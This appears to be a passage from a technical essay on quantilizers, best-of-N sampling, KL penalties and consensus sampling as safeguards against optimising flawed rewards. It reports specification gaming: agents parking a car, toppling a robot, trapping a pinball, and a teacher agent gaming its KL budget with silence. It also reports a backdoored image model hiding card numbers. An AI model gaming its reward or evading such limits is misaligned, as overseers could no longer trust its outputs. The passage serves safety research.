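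The bound also applies to randomness deficiency, the number of bits that a tailored description of a plan saves, and nobody has to compute the deficiency for the bound to hold. At most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the base's plans have a deficiency of k bits or more, so a plan chosen from N samples has one that high with probability at most $N \cdot 2^{-k}$. With 1,000 samples and a limit of 30 bits, that probability is less than one in a million. The universal test would therefore almost always accept the chosen plan, even with the goal as background, whereas it rejected the best plan in the surprisal band.

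Sampling also protects against dangers that the universal test could miss because they are complicated to describe, such as deleting the eight folders of contracts. The base deletes those folders with probability about $2^{-65}$, so the best of 1,000 samples deletes them with probability at most about $2^{-55}$.

A designer can still test the samples. If a fraction a of the base's plans pass the test and the system draws plans until N have passed, the multiplier becomes N/a. A false alarm rate of 1% hardly changes it. But if the system also discards unsuccessful plans and only one plan in 1,000 succeeds, that requirement alone multiplies the bound by 1,000.

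### Taylor's argument for quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers gave the idea its standard form. A q-quantilizer ranks the base's plans by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from them in the base's own proportions. Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, though a plan on the boundary may increase by less, so no set of plans becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

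A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 has the same worst-case multiplier as the best of 1,000 samples, but it selects more reliably. It always returns a plan from the top 0.1%, whereas the best of 1,000 samples falls outside the top 0.1% about 37% of the time. A system can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 100,000 plans and picking at random from the best 100, which takes 100 times as many samples. *Explained simply quantilizers* calls the best of N samples simpler and almost as good. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

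Taylor's argument for the method assumes that the usefulness score omits a cost c(x), never negative, for each plan x. The designer knows only that plans drawn from the base have a tolerable average cost, and wants a system whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that average, whatever c is.

This request implies a cap on each plan's probability. If the system gave some plan more than 1/q times its base probability P(x), the whole hidden cost might lie on that plan, and the system's expected cost would then exceed the cost limit. With each plan capped at P(x)/q, the system gets the highest expected score by giving the highest-scoring plan its full P(x)/q, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This rule is a quantilizer, so no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

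The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives two examples of the guarantee. A system that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) subtracts the hidden cost from the score. If the base's plans have an average hidden cost of k, the quantilizer's true value is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of $0 and a standard deviation of $100, and the average hidden cost is $1.

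| Fraction q | Average score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (plain sampling) | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| 10% | $175 | $10 | $165 |
| 2% | $242 | $50 | $192 |
| 1% | $267 | $100 | $167 |
| 0.1% | $337 | $1,000 | −$663 |

Harder selection raises the score slowly, but it raises the possible harm in proportion to 1/q. In this example, selecting the top 2% or 3% gives the best guarantee.

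Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that a system maximising the score minus a penalty for surprisal tends to settle on a single plan, which may carry unlimited hidden harm. A system that takes the top-scoring plan inside a surprisal band has the same fault. Both lack the random choice among plans that provides the protection in quantilization.

### Hidden benefits, and three video games

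Taylor's argument assumes that whatever the score omits is bad. Carey proves that the guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have an upper limit, but fails if both hidden benefits and hidden harms are unlimited. The base's plans might then look harmless on average only because great harms and great benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and drop the benefits. In that case, only plain sampling from the base has a guarantee. If harms have a limit and benefits don't, either plain sampling or outright maximising gives the best guarantee, and quantilizing, which lies between them, never gives a better one.

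Carey also tried the method in three simulated tasks with flawed scores, and an ordinary learning agent exploited the flaw in each one. In one task, the score rewarded being far to the right, so the agent parked a car on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In another, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they did better than the ordinary agent in all three tasks.

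Quantilizers did less well against a network that copied all the demonstrations. The 1% quantilizer was substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than plain copying in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The networks only approximate a quantilizer, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games, so the experiment is better evidence about learning from few examples than about the bound.

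### Where the bound is weak

The bound is a multiple of the base's probability of danger, so a more dangerous base gives a weaker bound. A real base can contain many dangerous plans, as the unauthorised changes in the office experiments showed, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If a base does damage in 1% of its plans and the damage raises the score, the best of 100 samples has up to a 63% chance of being a damaging plan.

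Showing that a danger is rare enough is expensive. A designer needs about 3 million runs without a particular harm to be 95% confident that a base causes it in fewer than one plan in a million. Those runs would cost $360,000 for one kind of job at Smékal's lowest typical cost of $0.12 a run. Somebody also has to recognise the harm if it occurs.

A disaster's rarity doesn't make a plan safe enough if the loss would be enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-dollar loss adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each plan, and taking the best of 1,000 plans can raise that to $1 million. The bound also applies to each plan separately, so a system that handles 10,000 jobs, each with up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, might cause ten disasters.

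Selecting at every step is far worse than selecting among whole plans. Suppose the score in the server example rewards renting servers. Drawing ten complete plans and keeping the best gives about 15 rentals on average, compared with 10 for the base. If the system instead draws ten options at each of the 80 steps and takes the best, it samples the same 800 steps in total but rents about 59 servers. Even drawing two options per step raises the chance of 30 or more rentals from about 1 in 86 million to 1 in 300. A whole plan can then become up to $2^{80}$ times as likely, although no single step becomes more than twice as likely.

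According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes a form of independence between the costs of different steps. That assumption is reasonable for spending, but it fails for ten rentals in a row, or for any harm that needs a particular combination of individually harmless steps.

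Training repeats the selection too. Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2's developers trained it on the best of several samples. If a developer trains a new base model on the best of 1,000 plans and repeats this twice, each time sampling from the latest model, the multiplier can reach a billion, even if the training copies the selected plans perfectly.

A plan can also hand the work to another system. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. That is a good answer when the base distribution consists of human cooks' plans, but a poor one when it consists of software plans that routinely launch an optimizer.

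### When the base rarely contains a good plan

Sampling works only if some of the sampled plans are good. If one plan in a million solves the problem, the system needs about a million samples to find one, which makes the multiplier about a million too.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a limit on every method that draws from a base and scores the results with an imperfect reward model. Let C measure how thinly the base covers the target plans (C is 1,000 if they make up a thousandth of the base), and let ε be the reward model's typical error on the base's outputs. For any such method, there is a case in which it falls short of the target by at least

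$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

If ε is 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1 and C is 1,000, the shortfall is about 0.08. More samples can't remove it, because the reward model's errors may be concentrated in the rare plans that the system is looking for.

Huang and colleagues prove that the best of N samples gets worse once N passes a threshold. They observed this decline on school maths problems, where accuracy fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative accepts or rejects samples to implement a χ² penalty, the kind Laidlaw and colleagues used, and its performance doesn't fall as N grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to any method that reweights the base's samples.

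*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the broader objection that a quantilizer is more dangerous to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. Finding a rarer and better plan means accepting a larger multiplier on the probability of everything else, including harmful plans, and N samples provide only $\log_2 N$ bits of selection. Asking a language model to write as an unusually capable person has the same problem. Carey pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted model is itself a kind of quantilizer, with q equal to the chance that a human would have written that prompt. For a long prompt, q is tiny and the guarantee is very weak.

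The objection is right about the guarantee, but the actual danger need not rise with it. If one plan in 1,000 is excellent, the best of 1,000 samples is excellent 63% of the time. If one plan in a million is dangerous and danger is unrelated to the score, the selected plan still has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. That chance approaches one in a thousand only if dangerous plans score near the top. A reply to the post adds that quantilizers were meant to be safer than a system that optimises without limit, not safer than the base, and that an unsafe base is a bigger worry than the loss from selecting.

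### KL penalties

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers, but most use a looser relative. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[R(x)] - \beta\, D(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where R is a learned reward, Q is the trained model's distribution, P is the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to $e^{R(x)/\beta}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An exactly optimal model with a bounded reward therefore has a guarantee like a quantilizer's.

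Without those conditions, a KL divergence limits only an average over plans. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples gives a divergence of at most 8.5 bits, and it causes a danger that has a one-in-a-million chance in a single sample less than 0.1% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could cause that danger 48% of the time, because without a cap on how much more likely each plan can become, it can use all of its divergence to make the dangerous plans more likely.

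*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how bad this can get when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose a fault in the reward makes it exceed t with probability 1/t². The policy almost always copies the base, but with probability 50/t it produces an output whose reward is above t. Such outputs average 2t, so they add about 100 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the base is 0.0012 bits when t is a million and under two millionths of a bit when t is a billion. The policy's average reward can therefore be made as high as desired with almost no KL divergence, even though its outputs are hardly ever better than the base's.

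When the tail is light, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the reward's errors are also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

Their result also applies when a system samples only from outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true quality back to that of the base, because almost every output that passes a very high threshold does so through an error. A quantilizer with a very small q would have the same problem.

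Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and found mostly light ones. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. If a policy produced the highest-reward text 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, far too little to justify the 19-bit penalty. They expect that future rewards could be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are. A designer can avoid the problem by capping the reward.

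The penalty also needs a base policy whose actions vary to some extent. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) fixed a base policy's average actions at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and made its actions vary less and less. As the variation shrank, the penalty's gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped.

In image models, a KL penalty may mostly delay the faults caused by optimising for a reward. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that the penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but that penalised and unpenalised models showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. For example, a model rewarded for including the right objects simplified the background or left it out. Adding a second reward, trained on human preferences, reduced and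 delayed the faults, but they could still dominate with enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early. The comparison with and without the penalty is based on how the pictures looked rather than on a measured rate of faults, but it fits the view that a penalty controls how fast a system moves away from the base and has little effect on the direction.

### A teacher who says nothing

All these bounds compare a system with its base, which is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to that model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

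An open-minded imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out much. For example, every observation so far fits the hypothesis that people behave as they always have until the first time it snows in July, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. If the change in behaviour takes Δ extra bits to state, an imitator that weights hypotheses by simplicity gives this hypothesis at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ as much weight as the one without the change. An agent that starts maximising the reward after the event then diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues. Δ can be small because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction. More training data rules out events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly.

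They tested a practical version with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, with an empty reply scoring 0.5 out of 1. The agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) in each 256-token conversation.

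The agent learned to say nothing. It used most of its budget early in the conversation to set up a pattern of mutual silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

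When conversations were longer but had the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence. A per-token average hides a one-off switch, just as surprisal per step hid a single strange action.

Limiting the number of sampled plans protects better against unlikely bad policies than a KL budget does. If an imitator gives a bad policy a probability of $2^{-50}$, a KL budget of 50 bits lets an agent adopt it with certainty. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 complete plans sampled from the same imitator would follow that policy less than once in a trillion times.

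Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is to make the imitator pessimistic. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 30%, 25% and 0.1%, it gets 0.1%. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the set includes an accurate model of the people being imitated, no action gets more probability than they would give it, so any KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to those people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build the full version or tested it on a language model.

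### Sampling only what several models agree on

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a similar idea with ordinary models. They assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Work out the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
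3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If no round accepts anything, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. The safe models assign a plan probabilities of $2^{-140}$ and $2^{-139}$, and the third, built to produce that plan, assigns it $2^{-100}$. The algorithm accepts the plan about once in 240 billion times. If all three models assign a plan the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it.

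In each round, the chance of producing a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. Over R rounds, the chance of a dangerous output is therefore at most R times the average for the s safest models. As with the best of N, this bound holds for every set of dangerous outputs, including those whose harm nobody can detect by inspection, such as an ordinary-looking picture with a secret message hidden in it. If a system then picks the best of N consensus samples, the multiplier is at most NR.

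The algorithm may refuse to answer. Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and define the overlap as the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. If the overlap is 0.2, the chance of no answer after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which falls below 1% after 44 rounds. But the overlap shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. If an output consists of 1,000 independent choices between A and B, and one model gives A a probability of 60% each time while the other gives it 40%, the overlap is less than two in a billion. Kalai and colleagues call small overlap between harmless language models a crucial limitation, and suggest that the method suits short or tightly specified answers better. A plan written in ordinary language would probably need a more standard format before the method could be used on it.

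The image experiment avoided this difficulty because two of its three sources were the same unmodified model and so overlapped completely. The third hid a fictitious card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts when allowed one round, and answered every prompt when allowed four. Picking a source at random would have returned a hidden number a third of the time. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but provides little evidence about models from different developers.

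*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which aims to guarantee both that the system stays safe and that it keeps answering. It tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds, identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task, and excludes them from the vote.

Agreement among models doesn't help when they share a fault. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreak prompts that work on many models. Models can also share ordinary carelessness. A vote among the agent products that Qu and colleagues tested might well have approved deleting the only backup of the passwords.
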